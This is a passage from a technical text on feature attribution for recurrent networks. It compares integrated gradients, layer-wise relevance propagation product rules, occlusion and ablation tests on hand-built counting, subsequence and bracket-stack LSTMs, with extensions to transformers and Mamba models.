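Using more integration steps cannot fix an unsuitable baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* illustrates this with the function $x_1x_2$ at the input (1, 1). A baseline of (0, 0) gives each input an attribution of 1/2, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. Both results are correct, but the second explains only the effect of changing $x_2$.

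Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and has an output near zero. They found that the zero vector works well for text, although it is not a valid input, because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. This reason does not apply to hand-built networks, which have no trained embeddings. The zero vector gives a True logit of 0 in all three of Hao's True-or-False networks, but in the stack network it gives 0.762 for None, because an empty stack is the correct reading of an empty input. The network gives the same output for None on `()`, so the scores for None must sum to zero even though None is the right answer.

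The straight path can also be a problem. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that a path from zero may pass through inputs unlike any in the training data, where nothing constrains the model's gradients. The automaton network is a clear example, because its designer never intended it to read inputs such as an *a* scaled to 60%.

A baseline can also be another real input. Arora and colleagues use integrated gradients to find the components of a language model that matter for a task, with a path between paired inputs that require different answers. For the string acb, the baseline could be ccb, which is False. Only the first symbol changes along the path, so in both subsequence networks the c and the b get exactly zero and the a gets the whole difference in the logit. The erratic scores on the automaton network disappear, but the heatmap now explains only why the string is True with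 an a in first place and False with a c there.

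## Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation runs the network once, on the actual input, and needs no baseline or path of weakened inputs. It then works backwards from the logit, dividing it among the values that produced it. Each value's share is its relevance.

Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, explains the method with the example of Alice, who has two part-time jobs and pays tax on her total income. Suppose the first job pays $300, the second pays $100, and Alice keeps $320 after tax. The method credits $240 to the first job and $80 to the second. It divides the after-tax income in proportion to what each job paid, whatever the tax function is.

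### The backward pass

The output unit for the class being explained starts with relevance equal to its logit, $\hat y_c$, and all other output units start with 0. Other starting values are possible. Hao, for example, studies why a language model continues "The keys on the table" with "are" and not "is" by starting from the difference between the two words' logits.

At a unit that adds up weighted inputs, $z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}a_i + b_j$, the epsilon rule gives each input a share of the unit's relevance in proportion to its term in the sum:

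$$
R_{i\leftarrow j} = \frac{w_{ji}\,a_i}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\,R_j
$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$, which is 0.001 in Hao's tests, prevents division by zero. The bias $b_j$ also receives a share of the relevance, and this share is not propagated further because a bias has no inputs. The symbols' scores therefore add up to the logit only if the biases receive no relevance. A function of one variable, such as tanh, passes all its relevance to its input.

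In an LSTM, the relevance of the final hidden state passes to the final cell state. The cell state is a sum of two terms, the old memory $f_t c_{t-1}$ and the new contribution $i_t g_t$, so the epsilon rule applies again. For each unit,

$$
\begin{aligned}
R(i_t g_t) &= \frac{i_t g_t}{c_t + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(c_t)}\,R(c_t)\\
R(c_{t-1}) &= \frac{f_t c_{t-1}}{c_t + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(c_t)}\,R(c_t) + R(h_{t-1})
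\end{aligned}
$$

The product rule determines whether the relevance of $i_t g_t$ goes to the cell input $g_t$, the gate $i_t$, or both. LRP then divides the cell input's share among the current symbol, the previous hidden state and the bias. $R(h_{t-1})$ is the total relevance that the previous hidden state receives this way. The procedure then repeats one time step earlier.

If $\varepsilon$ is zero, the gates receive nothing and the cell input doesn't depend on the previous hidden state, the intermediate cell states cancel. Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*, derive a formula for this case, which in the present notation is

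$$
R(i_t g_t) = \Big(\prod_{s=t+1}^{T} f_s\Big)\; i_t g_t\;\frac{R(c_T)}{c_T}
$$

A symbol's score is thus its contribution to the memory, multiplied by the later forget gates and a factor that is the same for all symbols. If the forget gates are below 1, the scores fade exponentially towards the start of the string. With forget gates of 0.881, as in the opening worked example, a score shrinks to 28% of its size over ten steps.

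### Four rules for a product

The epsilon rule divides relevance among the terms of a sum, so it doesn't determine how to divide a product's relevance between a gate and the signal it multiplies. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) proposed the signal-take-all rule, which gives all the relevance to the signal and none to the gate. They reasoned that the gate already affects how much relevance the product receives, because it scales the product in the forward pass.

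*Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement* (Poerner, Roth and Schütze, 2018) describes the same rule differently, treating a gate as a weight that changes from one time step to the next. Gates therefore receive no relevance, because weights never do.

The 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues compares this rule with three others. Write $z_g$ for the input to the gate's sigmoid, $z_s$ for the input to the signal's tanh, and $R_p$ for the relevance of their product. The last two columns show what each rule gives on aaabb in the counting network, computed from the weights with the rule applied only at the input gate:

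| Rule | Gate receives | Signal receives | Each a | Each b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-take-all | $0$ | $R_p$ | 0.432 | −0.432 |
| Proportional | $\frac{z_g}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ | $\frac{z_s}{z_g+z_s}R_p$ | 0.0043 | 0.0044 |
| Absolute | $\frac{\lvert z_g\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_p$ | $\frac{\lvert z_s\rvert}{\lvert z_g\rvert+\lvert z_s\rvert}R_p$ | 0.0043 | −0.0043 |
| Half | $\frac12 R_p$ | $\frac12 R_p$ | 0.216 | −0.216 |

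The input gate receives 50 and the cell input only 0.5 or −0.5, so the proportional and absolute rules send about 99% of the relevance to the gate. The gate's only input is a bias, which absorbs that relevance. The proportional rule also gives the b's the wrong sign, because it multiplies a negative relevance by a negative share.

Arras and colleagues support the signal-take-all rule with a Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a chosen point by its slopes there. They assume that the product's relevance is proportional to the product itself:

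$$
\hat R_p(z_g, z_s) = \sigma(z_g)\tanh(z_s)\,c_p
$$

Here $c_p$ is a constant. They expand this function around the nearest point where it is zero, so that the slopes account for all of the relevance. A sigmoid is never zero, so the function can only be zero where $z_s = 0$, and the nearest such point is $(z_g, 0)$. The first-order terms are

$$
\underbrace{\sigma'(z_g)\tanh(0)\,c_p\,(z_g - z_g)}_{\text{gate}} = 0, \qquad
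\underbrace{\sigma(z_g)\tanh'(0)\,c_p\,(z_s - 0)}_{\text{signal}} = \sigma(z_g)\,z_s\,c_p
$$

The gate's term is zero because the gate's input is the same at both points. The signal's term should equal the whole relevance, but it contains $z_s$ where the function has $\tanh(z_s)$. The two match exactly only if the network uses the identity or a ReLU in place of the tanh. For a counter step with $z_s = 0.7$, the signal's term is 16% too large. In the stack network, $|z_s|$ is at least 75 whenever a bracket is open, so the signal's term is at least 75 times too large. The expansion is therefore a reasonable motivation for the rule, but it doesn't prove that the rule suits saturated networks.

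Evidence from trained networks also supports signal-take-all. On an LSTM that classified film reviews, Arras and colleagues found the other three rules little better than random choice at picking out the words that supported a class. Signal-take-all was also the only rule to pass their tests on LSTMs that add or subtract numbers.

Hao uses the signal-take-all rule throughout. All the following results assume it unless they name another rule.

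### Counts that return to zero

In the counting network, all gates are 1 and the cell input depends only on the current symbol. The formula for the accumulated memory therefore applies. If a string has $k$ more a's than b's, then $c_T = kv$ and each a gets

$$
R_a = v\cdot\frac{\tanh(kv)}{kv} = \frac{\tanh(kv)}{k}
$$

This is exactly the score that integrated gradients gives.

The agreement ends if the count returns to zero anywhere in the string. On aabbb, the cell state goes through $v$, $2v$, $v$, 0 and $-v$, and the True logit is −0.432. In the last step the old memory is 0 and the final b contributes $-v$, so the b receives all of the relevance and the old memory receives none. The four earlier symbols then have nothing to divide:

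| Method | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients (exact) | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 | −0.43 |
| Relevance propagation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.43 |

Both rows add up to the logit, so a completeness check doesn't detect the error. The relevance-propagation heatmap suggests that the string is False because of its last symbol alone, although deleting any other b would have the same effect on the count.

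On aaabbb, the logit is 0, so relevance propagation has nothing to distribute and the heatmap is blank. Integrated gradients gives 0.46 to each a and −0.46 to each b.

The zeros come from the order of the calculation. Without $\varepsilon$, the formula would multiply by a cell state of 0 and then divide by the same 0 when it reaches the previous time step. The multiplication and division cancel algebraically, but a computer evaluates 0/0. Adding $\varepsilon$ changes this to 0/0.001, which gives 0 instead of the correct value.

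If the gates are slightly below 1, the cell state after such a prefix is a small number $c$ instead of 0. The relevance that reaches this cell state is proportional to $c$. Dividing it among the earlier terms should divide by $c$ again, but the epsilon rule divides by $c + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(c)$. Every earlier symbol's score therefore shrinks by the factor

$$
\frac{c}{c + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(c)} = \frac{|c|}{|c| + \varepsilon}
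$$

The factor is 0.998 at a count of 1 or −1, where $|c| = 0.462$, so it makes no visible difference there. It falls to one half when $|c| = \varepsilon$. If the count returns to zero several times in a string, the relevance is reduced by such a factor at each return.

Hao suspected that saturation caused the blank prefixes and tested this on the versions of the counting network with smaller $m$ described earlier. On the same 1,000 random strings that served to measure their accuracy, Hao counted how often prefixes with equal numbers of a's and b's got scores of 0. The third column below applies the shrinkage factor to the average cell state that Hao reports:

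| $m$ | Average cell state when the count returns to 0 | Relevance kept at that cell state | Blank prefixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.00874 | 90% | 0.2% |
| 5 | −0.00348 | 78% | 2.2% |
| 6 | −0.00132 | 57% | 6.5% |
| 7 | −0.000491 | 33% | 22.0% |
| 8 | −0.000181 | 15% | 42.1% |
| 9 | −0.0000668 | 6% | 69.9% |
| 10 | −0.0000246 | 2% | 92.3% |
| 11 | −0.00000905 | 0.9% | 98.7% |
| 12 | −0.00000333 | 0.3% | 99.8% |

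The two right-hand columns move in opposite directions, as expected if $\varepsilon$ causes the problem. But the factor doesn't predict the percentages. At $m = 7$, an average return to zero leaves a third of the relevance, yet 22% of the prefixes are blank. The cell state and the number of returns both vary between strings, and Hao doesn't state how small a score had to be to count as 0.

Lowering $m$ is a poor fix because the networks with the fewest blank prefixes are also the least accurate. Reducing $\varepsilon$ would help with the networks whose gates are slightly open, but not with the original network with $m = 50$, where the cell state after aabb is exactly 0.

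A better remedy is to avoid the division. *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) computes relevance for Mamba models, a newer family of sequence networks, by taking gradient times input while holding certain factors constant in the backward pass, so that the rest is linear. For the counting network, this means holding the gates constant and writing each $\tanh(z)$ as $z$ times the constant $\tanh(z)/z$. The backward pass then never divides by an intermediate cell state, and the scores on aabbb become 0.43 for each a and −0.43 for each b. If the constant is set to its limit of 1 at $z = 0$, even aaabbb gets the same scores as with integrated gradients.

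### Symbols that act through a gate

The subsequence counter network has no such cancellation because its counters never go down. The product rule causes a different problem here, because it gives no relevance to gates. On acb, the True logit of 0.53 comes from counter 5, whose only term is the step that the b added, so the b gets 0.53. The a gets 0 because it contributed by opening the gate for that step.

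Every symbol whose only role is to open a gate also gets 0. In abcab, both a's get 0, the two b's get 0.41 and 0.42, and the c gets 0.53. The first b completes ab and also opens the gate that lets the c complete bc, but its score reflects only the completion of ab. The a's would still get 0 if no gate were saturated, whereas the zeros that gradient times input gives to the a's in aacb depend on saturation.

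The half rule looks like an obvious correction. At the input gate of counter 5, it would send half of 0.53, or 0.27, to the gate. The gate's input is the sum of a term from counter 1 and a bias:

$$
2m h_1 - m = 54.0 - 50 = 4.0
$$

The epsilon rule divides the gate's relevance in proportion to these terms. Counter 1 gets $54.0/4.0 = 13.5$ times the gate's relevance and the bias gets $-12.5$ times. The a therefore gets a score of about 3.6, nearly seven times the logit, and the bias gets −3.3. The large negative bias keeps the gate shut until an a arrives, so the inflated score is a direct result of how the network stores the a.

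That figure assumes that only the input gate of counter 5 divides its relevance equally. The a's relevance passes through several other products on its way back, and applying the half rule to them reduces the score:

| Products that follow the half rule | Score of the a | Score of the b |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.53 |
| Input gate of counter 5 | 3.6 | 0.27 |
| All input gates | 1.8 | 0.27 |
| All products, including forget and output gates | 0.22 | 0.13 |

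The last row looks reasonable only because each open gate on the a's path sends half of the relevance into a bias, which happens to offset most of the inflation. Each additional c between the a and the b would send the a's relevance through one more forget gate and halve its score.

Arras, Montavon and colleagues also describe a version of the epsilon rule that divides the bias's share equally among the inputs. Counter 1 is the only unit with a nonzero weight into the gate of counter 5. If it receives the whole share, the a and the b get 0.27 each, which are also their Shapley values. The correction fails at the gate of counter 6, which has two inputs, the counter for b's and the counter for d's. On the string bc, half of the bias's share would go to the unused counter for d's, and the b would still get 1.9.

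The signal-take-all rule fails more completely on the subsequence automaton network. Earlier symbols influence the output only through the input gates, so the rule assigns the entire logit, 0.642, to the last symbol of both acb and acba.

The half rule produces a different error here. On acb, applying it to all input gates gives 1.64 to the a, 0.73 to the c and 0.32 to the b, so the irrelevant c scores higher than the b that completes the pair. At each step back, the gate's bias of −50 multiplies the relevance by 4.5 and the half rule halves it, so each symbol gets about 2.3 times the score of the next one. Ten more c's between the a and the b would make the a's score more than 3,000 times larger.

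### Finding the matching bracket

Relevance propagation does clearly better than the other four methods only on the stack network, where it is the only method that produces reasonable heatmaps in Hao's tests. The signal-take-all rule suits the stack because the network copies brackets from place to place as signals and uses its gates only to decide where the copies go.

When a closing bracket arrives, the network chooses the new top item from the sign of a sum over the stored items, each multiplied by a power of two. Suppose the items beneath the top are `(`, `[` and `(`, from the bottom up. All three have hidden values of the same size, with a negative sign for the square bracket, so their terms are in the ratio

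$$
2 : -4 : 8
$$

The terms add up to 6, so the three items receive 1/3, −2/3 and 4/3 of the relevance. The top item, which is the bracket that must be closed next, gets the largest share because its power of two is the largest.

The relevance then follows the copies back to the symbols that created them. On `([([]`, with room for four brackets, the weights give these scores for the logit of `)`, which is 0.762:

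| Symbol | `(` | `[` | `(` | `[` | `]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.34 | −0.51 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 |

The scores differ slightly from the shares because the sum for the top item also includes the stored items when an opening bracket arrives. As a result, the third bracket passes about 9% of its relevance to the first.

Hao observes the same pattern in the heatmaps. The matching bracket scores highest, and the other open brackets get smaller scores the deeper they are in the stack, negative if they are of the other type. The last two symbols get 0, although the closing bracket makes the network search for a new top item. The closing bracket acts only through gates, as the a does in acb.

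The sizes of the scores are harder to interpret. On the shorter string `[([]`, the two stored items get shares of −1 and 2, so the matching bracket scores 1.52, which is twice the logit, and the first bracket scores −0.76. If the first bracket were round instead of square, the shares would be 1/3 and 2/3 and both scores would be positive. The output would be the same either way because the tanh maps any clearly positive sum to 1.

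For the output None, Hao reports negative scores for opening brackets, which is sensible because they are evidence against an empty stack. A bias can inflate these scores even under the signal-take-all rule. On `[([]`, the logit for None is −0.76, but the scores computed from the weights are −0.49, −1.61 and −1.61 for the three opening brackets. The bias of the unit that records an empty stack receives a score of +2.94.

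### An event that only opens a gate

The a in acb gets no credit because of how Hao wrote the network, but the 2019 chapter by Arras and colleagues shows that training can produce the same arrangement.

They used a game in which an agent moves left or right along a line to find a moneybag and then collect as many coins as possible. Coins collected before the moneybag are worth nothing, and the agent receives all of its reward at the end. They trained an LSTM to predict this final reward from a record of the game. At each step, the record had four binary features: whether the agent had the moneybag, whether it had collected a coin, and which of the two moves it had made.

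They then used relevance propagation to divide the predicted reward among the steps. With the signal-take-all rule, the coins collected after the moneybag received relevance and the moneybag received none. The LSTM had learned to store the moneybag in one memory cell, which opened the input gate of another cell that counted coins. This is the same arrangement as counters 1 and 5 in the subsequence counter network, with the moneybag corresponding to the a and the coins to the b's.

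The half and proportional rules assigned relevance to the moneybag and to the moves that led to it. In a game where the agent never found the moneybag, they correctly assigned none to the coins. Arras and colleagues illustrate these results with individual games and don't report how often each rule assigned relevance to the moneybag.

They also mention that a small amount of relevance is lost in the gates, particularly at the first time step. The same loss appears in the subsequence counter network if one applies the half rule to all input gates. Half of the a's relevance then stays in the gate of counter 1, because that gate's only input is a bias.

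The practical purpose of this experiment was to help an agent learn when the reward comes only at the end, which makes it hard to work out which actions earned it. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) addresses this by training an LSTM to predict the total reward and then crediting each action with its contribution to the prediction. An attribution method that assigns no relevance to the moneybag would fail to reward the agent for the most important action in the game.

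Arjona-Medina and colleagues considered relevance propagation and integrated gradients for this purpose but preferred a simpler method. After every step, the LSTM predicts the total reward, and the change in that prediction is the step's contribution. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients use information from later in the sequence to score an earlier step, and the researchers expected this to make the redistributed reward vary too much. In the moneybag game, picking up the bag should raise the prediction at once, so the simpler method can credit that step without tracing relevance through the gates.

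### LSTMs designed for relevance propagation

One can also change the network so that the method can misassign relevance in fewer places. Arras and colleagues describe three such designs, each simpler than the last.

In the first, the forget gate is always 1, so early symbols keep their full credit. The cell input is always positive, so the memory can only grow and contributions can't cancel. The cell input depends only on the current symbol, while the input and output gates depend only on the memory cells' previous outputs. All of a symbol's relevance therefore has to pass through the cell input when the symbol arrives. Negative biases on the cell input and the input gate keep small positive contributions from filling the memory.

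The second design also removes the output gate. An output gate can hide a symbol's contribution and reveal it much later, which makes it hard to tell when the contribution occurred. The moneybag experiment used this design. The third design has no gates, and its memory is a running sum of the cell inputs.

The subsequence counter network is very close to the second design. Its forget and output gates are always open, its cell inputs are never negative, and its input gates depend only on earlier hidden values. The design still requires choosing a product rule for the input gates, as the scores for acb show. Arras and colleagues suggest input-gate biases between −1 and −4, which should cause less inflation under the half rule. With a bias of −4 and a total gate input of 4, for example, the earlier memory cell gets twice the gate's relevance instead of 13.5 times.

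The counting network would need a larger change because its single counter has to go down as well as up. One could use two counters that only go up, one for a's and one for b's, and subtract their hidden values at the output. With the original step size, the logit for aabbb is then $0.728 - 0.882 = -0.154$. Each a gets a relevance of 0.36 and each b gets −0.29, so no symbol loses its relevance when the counts are equal partway through.

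This solution has drawbacks. The scores of a's and b's are no longer equal in size, and a string with equal numbers of each still gets a blank heatmap. The difference between the two hidden values also shrinks as the string grows, because both approach 1. Arras and colleagues expect their simplified LSTMs can often solve the same problems as standard ones, though perhaps with more memory cells.

### Product rules in transformers and Mamba models

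Newer networks also contain products, so researchers have had to make the same choice for them. A transformer compares a query vector with a key vector to compute an attention weight for each earlier position. It then multiplies that weight by a value vector, which carries the information from that position. The attention weight has a role similar to a gate's.

Arras, Puri and colleagues point out in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) that an earlier extension of relevance propagation to transformers amounts to the signal-take-all rule. The extension treats the attention weights as constants, so all relevance goes to the values. A word that matters only because it directs attention to another word therefore gets no relevance for doing so.

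Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, instead give half of the relevance to the attention weights and half to the values. According to *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025), the attention weights' half goes back through the softmax, which turns comparison scores into weights, and is then split equally between the queries and the keys.

The softmax needs its own rule because when all $N$ of its inputs are zero, each output is $1/N$ rather than zero. Achtibat and colleagues treat this nonzero output as a hidden bias and let it absorb part of the relevance. They report more faithful heatmaps than earlier methods on several language and image models. Like the half rule in Hao's networks, their rule loses some relevance to a bias.

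Mamba models are closer to LSTMs. They carry a state from one symbol to the next and multiply it by factors that depend on the current input:

$$
h_t = \bar A_t h_{t-1} + \bar B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t
$$

Here $\bar A_t$ acts as a forget gate and $\bar B_t$ as an input gate. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues hold $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ constant in the backward pass, so these gates again receive no relevance. Each Mamba block then multiplies the output by another factor computed from the input, and they apply the half rule to this product. Plain gradient times input would count the relevance there twice, once for each factor.

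They tested both choices by removing parts of the input in order of relevance and measuring how the model's output changed. Higher scores are better:

| Version of the method | Film reviews | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 1.978 | 4.715 |
| Final factor gets nothing | 1.577 | 3.592 |
| $\bar A_t$, $\bar B_t$ and $C_t$ not held constant | 0.577 | 0.144 |

The best method thus uses signal-take-all inside the memory and the half rule after it. The experiment doesn't compare the two rules inside the memory, since the last row uses ordinary gradients for the products there. It also measures average performance on natural data, where few inputs may depend on a symbol that acts only through $\bar A_t$ or $\bar B_t$. Such a symbol would still get no relevance for that effect, just as the a in acb gets none.

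*Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) argues for defining relevance rules on elementary operations, such as multiplication, instead of on whole layers, because researchers keep inventing new types of layer. The half rule fits easily into such a system because it treats both factors alike. Signal-take-all requires knowing which factor is the gate, which can't be determined from the operation alone.

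## Removing symbols: occlusion and the ablation test

Occlusion needs neither derivatives nor rules for passing relevance backwards. It replaces one symbol's vector with zeros, runs the network again and records how far the logit falls. If $X$ is the table of input vectors and $X_{t\to 0}$ is the same table with row $t$ set to zero, the score of symbol $t$ is

$$
R_t = \hat y_c(X) - \hat y_c(X_{t\to 0})
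$$

Occlusion needs $T$ extra runs of $T$ steps each for a string of $T$ symbols, so the computation grows with the square of the length. Relevance propagation and the gradient methods without integration need only one forward and one backward pass, as Arras and colleagues point out. But because occlusion compares the outputs for two separate inputs, a jump between them affects the score even if the function is flat at both.

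The zero vector causes difficulty because Hao's networks respond to it in different ways. The scores and intermediate values below are computed from those networks' weights.

### A skipped step in the counter networks

In the counting network and the subsequence counter network, a zero vector has the same effect as skipping a step, so occluding a symbol is equivalent to deleting it. This is true only because the cell input has no bias. If it had one, a zero vector would still change the LSTM's memory.

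For a string with $k$ more a's than b's, the counting network gives

$$
R_a = \tanh(kv) - \tanh((k-1)v), \qquad R_b = \tanh(kv) - \tanh((k+1)v)
$$

On aaabb, each a scores 0.432 and each b scores −0.296. The signs are right, but the magnitudes differ because removing an a lowers the count from 1 to 0, where the final tanh is steep, while removing a b raises it from 1 to 2, where the tanh is flatter. Hao observes more generally that the less frequent symbol gets scores of smaller magnitude.

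Occlusion can handle counts that return to zero. On aabbb, where relevance propagation credits only the last b, occlusion gives 0.296 to each a and −0.432 to each b. On aaabbb, every symbol scores 0.432 or −0.432. However, the scores don't satisfy completeness. On aaaaa, each a gets 0.029, for a total of 0.14, although the logit is 0.981. The total is low because occlusion removes only one symbol at a time, and removing one a out of five barely changes the output.

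In the subsequence counter network, removing either the a or the b from acb destroys the only pair. The a and the b therefore each score 0.533, the whole logit, and the c scores 0. Occlusion gives full credit to every necessary symbol, so the scores here sum to twice the logit.

If two symbols can substitute for each other, occlusion gives neither much credit. In aacb, each a scores only 0.008, while the b scores 0.540. The a's score slightly above zero because a single a opens the gate of counter 5 to 0.982, and two open it fully.

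Both effects appear in abcab, where the scores differ clearly from those of relevance propagation:

| Method | a | b | c | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.30 | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.003 | 0.30 |
| Relevance propagation | 0 | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.42 |

Occlusion scores the first b highest because it counts both of that b's roles, not only its completion of ab. The first a gets credit because the first b completes nothing without it. The second a gets almost none because the first a has already opened the gate for the last b.

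### A reset in the automaton network

In the subsequence automaton network, a zero vector returns the automaton to its starting state, so the network continues as if the string began with the next symbol. Hao explains that a symbol's score is nonzero exactly when the network classifies the part of the string after it differently from the whole string.

On acb, the True logit is 0.642, and occlusion has these effects:

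| Occluded symbol | What remains after the reset | True logit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | cb | 0 | 0.642 |
| c | b | 0 | 0.642 |
| b | nothing | 0 | 0.642 |

The c lights up as brightly as the other two symbols. Occluding it erases the a, and without the a there is no pair.

The same reasoning gives the heatmap for any True string. Every symbol before the start of the latest-starting listed pair scores 0, because the rest of the string still contains that pair. Every symbol from that start to the end of the string scores 0.642. The bright part of the heatmap therefore covers all of acba, the last three symbols of aacb and the last two of abcab.

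Hao's rule needs an exception for the last symbol, because nothing follows it. The reset leaves both logits at 0, so the last symbol always scores 0.642 for the chosen class. For example, only the final c is highlighted in the False heatmap for aacc, although the string would still be False without it.

Deleting the symbol and closing the gap would avoid the reset. The scores on acb would then be 0.642, 0 and 0.642, as desired. Arras and colleagues mention this variant, called omission, but leave it out of their comparison because it did worse than occlusion in an earlier experiment on grammatical agreement.

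### A faulty pop in the stack network

The stack network has no weights meant for a zero vector, so one has to work out from the gates what happens. Let $\alpha_t$ be 1 or −1 for an opening bracket and 0 otherwise, as before, and let $\kappa_t$ be 1 for a closing bracket and 0 otherwise. For place $j$ beneath the top, Hao's weights give

$$
\begin{aligned}
i_{j,t} &= \sigma\big(m(2(n_j - n_{j+1}) - 1 - 2\kappa_t)\big)\\
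f_{j,t} &= \sigma\big(m(1 + 2|\alpha_t| - 2(n_{j+1} - n_{j+2}))\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Here the $n$s are the hidden values of the height units after the previous symbol, with 0 for any beyond the $k$th. A zero vector makes both $\alpha_t$ and $\kappa_t$ zero. The forget gate then behaves as it does for a closing bracket, and the input gate as it does for an opening one. If the stack has height $s$, with $0 < s < k$, the result is a mixture of the two operations:

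| | Opening bracket | Closing bracket | Zero vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| New top item | The new bracket | The next item down | The next item down |
| Height | Rises by 1 | Falls by 1 | Falls by 1 |
| Old top item | Moves to place $s$ | Disappears | Leaves a copy in place $s$ |

The zero vector removes the top bracket but leaves a stray copy of it in memory, and both effects distort the heatmaps. On an empty stack, it has neither effect.

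The removal matters most when the occluded symbol is the last one. In each of the following strings, the last bracket alone determines the answer `]`, whose logit is 0.762:

| String | Top after occluding the last bracket | Logit for `]` | Score of the last bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| `([` | None | 0 | 0.76 |
| `(([` | `(` | −0.76 | 1.52 |
| `[([` | `[` | 0.76 | 0 |

Occluding the last bracket removes it, pops the one before it, and exposes the one before that. In `[([`, the exposed bracket is also square, so the logit stays the same and the matching bracket gets no credit. This accounts for one of the inconsistencies that Hao reports, where occlusion fails to highlight the final bracket of `([[([`. There too, the zero vector pops a round bracket and exposes a square one.

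The stray copy has its effect later. It sits above all the real items beneath the top, so it has the largest power of two in the sum that selects a new top item. At the next closing bracket it can outweigh them. The following run shows `[([]` with its round bracket occluded, on a stack with room for three:

| Input | Places 1 and 2 | Top |
|---|---|---|
| `[` | 0, 0 | −1 |
| zero vector | −1, 0 | 0 |
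| `[` | −1, 0 | −1 |
| `]` | −1, 0 | −1 |

The last step should leave an empty stack, but the copy of the first bracket returns to the top. The logit for `)` falls from 0.762 to −0.762, so the round bracket scores 1.52. The other three brackets score 0, so this heatmap is exactly what Hao expects.

The result is correct partly by accident. When the zero vector replaces the third bracket instead, it pops the round bracket that the answer depends on. The closing bracket then brings the stray copy of that round bracket back to the top of the stack, so the logit is unchanged.

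On `[([][()`, the errors don't cancel. The answer is `]`, which matches the fifth symbol. That symbol scores 1.52, but so does the third, which the fourth immediately closes. Replacing the third symbol with zeros leaves a stray round bracket in place 2, which stays there until the final closing bracket and then outweighs the square one. This explains the one wrongly highlighted bracket that Hao reports in this heatmap.

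Hao also reports a highlighted bracket for the answer None on `([[]])`, but the published weights don't produce this highlight. A zero vector lowers the stack height just as a closing bracket does, so the stack ends up empty no matter which bracket is occluded, and all scores should be 0.

### How the ablation test works

Looking at a few heatmaps doesn't show how often a method goes wrong. To compare the methods on more strings, Hao uses an ablation test that Bach and colleagues proposed in 2015. For the subsequence task it runs as follows:

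1. Take a True string and compute its heatmap for the True logit.
2. Delete the symbol with the highest score.
3. If the string still contains ab, bc, cd or dc, compute a new heatmap and delete again.
4. Otherwise stop, and record what share of the original string is gone.

A good method finds the symbols that hold the pairs together, so it should need few deletions. Hao ran the test on 100 random strings for each of the two subsequence networks. The counting network didn't need it because its heatmaps are easy to read, and on the stack network the gradient-based methods have no scores to rank. These are the average percentages deleted, with standard deviations, from the fewest deletions on the counter network to the most:

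| Method | Subsequence counter network | Subsequence automaton network |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 42.7 ± 3.8 | 42.7 ± 3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 47.5 ± 7.6 | 94.9 ± 2.9 |
| Occlusion | 61.8 ± 12.2 | 52.6 ± 11.7 |
| Relevance propagation | 64.3 ± 12.7 | 96.0 ± 2.5 |
| Gradient times input | 65.7 ± 14.4 | 96.0 ± 2.5 |
| Random order | 96.1 ± 2.5 | 96.1 ± 2.5 |
| Saliency | 97.8 ± 1.1 | 96.0 ± 2.5 |

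The two reference values depend only on the strings. Random deletion leaves a shorter random string at every stage. If the four symbols are equally likely, the probability that a random string of $r$ symbols contains no listed pair is

$$
P_r = \frac{2^{r+1} + r\,2^{r-1} - 1 + \tfrac12 r(r-1)}{4^r}
$$

$P_r$ is 0.75 for two symbols and 0.27 for four. Summing $P_r$ over all lengths gives the average number of symbols left when the test stops, which is 2.8. Hao doesn't state how long the strings were, but 2.8 symbols are 3.9% of a string of about 72. At that length, the formula also gives the right standard deviation, 2.5 percentage points.

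The best possible result is much lower because a string can lose all its pairs and still be long. It can't keep both c's and d's, since c and d form a pair in either order, but it can keep all its a's and c's. Alternatively, it can keep all its d's, the b's up to some point, and the a's after that point. Either option keeps about half the string, and choosing the better one for each string brings the deleted share somewhat below 50%.

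### Why the automaton network gives chance results

On the automaton network, saliency, gradient times input and relevance propagation all give their highest score to the last symbol. For all three, the ablation test deletes symbols in the same order, from the end of the string backwards, so their results are identical. The remaining symbols are the beginning of a random string, which is itself a random string, so the test must give the same result as random deletion even though the order of deletion is predictable.

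Integrated gradients does only slightly better. It credits symbols for passing on the automaton's state, such as the c in acb, and most of these symbols are irrelevant to the pairs.

Occlusion appears to succeed, with a lower figure than on the counter network, but the result depends on how the test breaks ties. The heatmap is a uniform band, so many symbols share the highest score, and Hao doesn't say which of them the test deletes first. Software usually picks the first of the tied symbols, which here is the first symbol of the pair that starts latest. Deleting it always destroys at least one pair.

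Repeating this amounts to reading the string from right to left and deleting every symbol that forms a pair with one already kept. The procedure deletes about half of the symbols in most strings and three quarters in about one string in six. For random strings of 72 symbols, the expected share deleted is 52%, almost exactly Hao's figure. If occlusion broke ties by deleting the last symbol instead, it would delete from the end like the other methods, and the share would be about 96%. Its good result on this network therefore depends as much on the tie-breaking rule as on the scores.

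### Why the counter network separates the methods

With relevance propagation, the ablation test never deletes an a on the counter network, because an a only opens a gate and scores 0. The test therefore has to delete every b after the first a (about a quarter of the string), along with most of the c's or most of the d's, and sometimes both.

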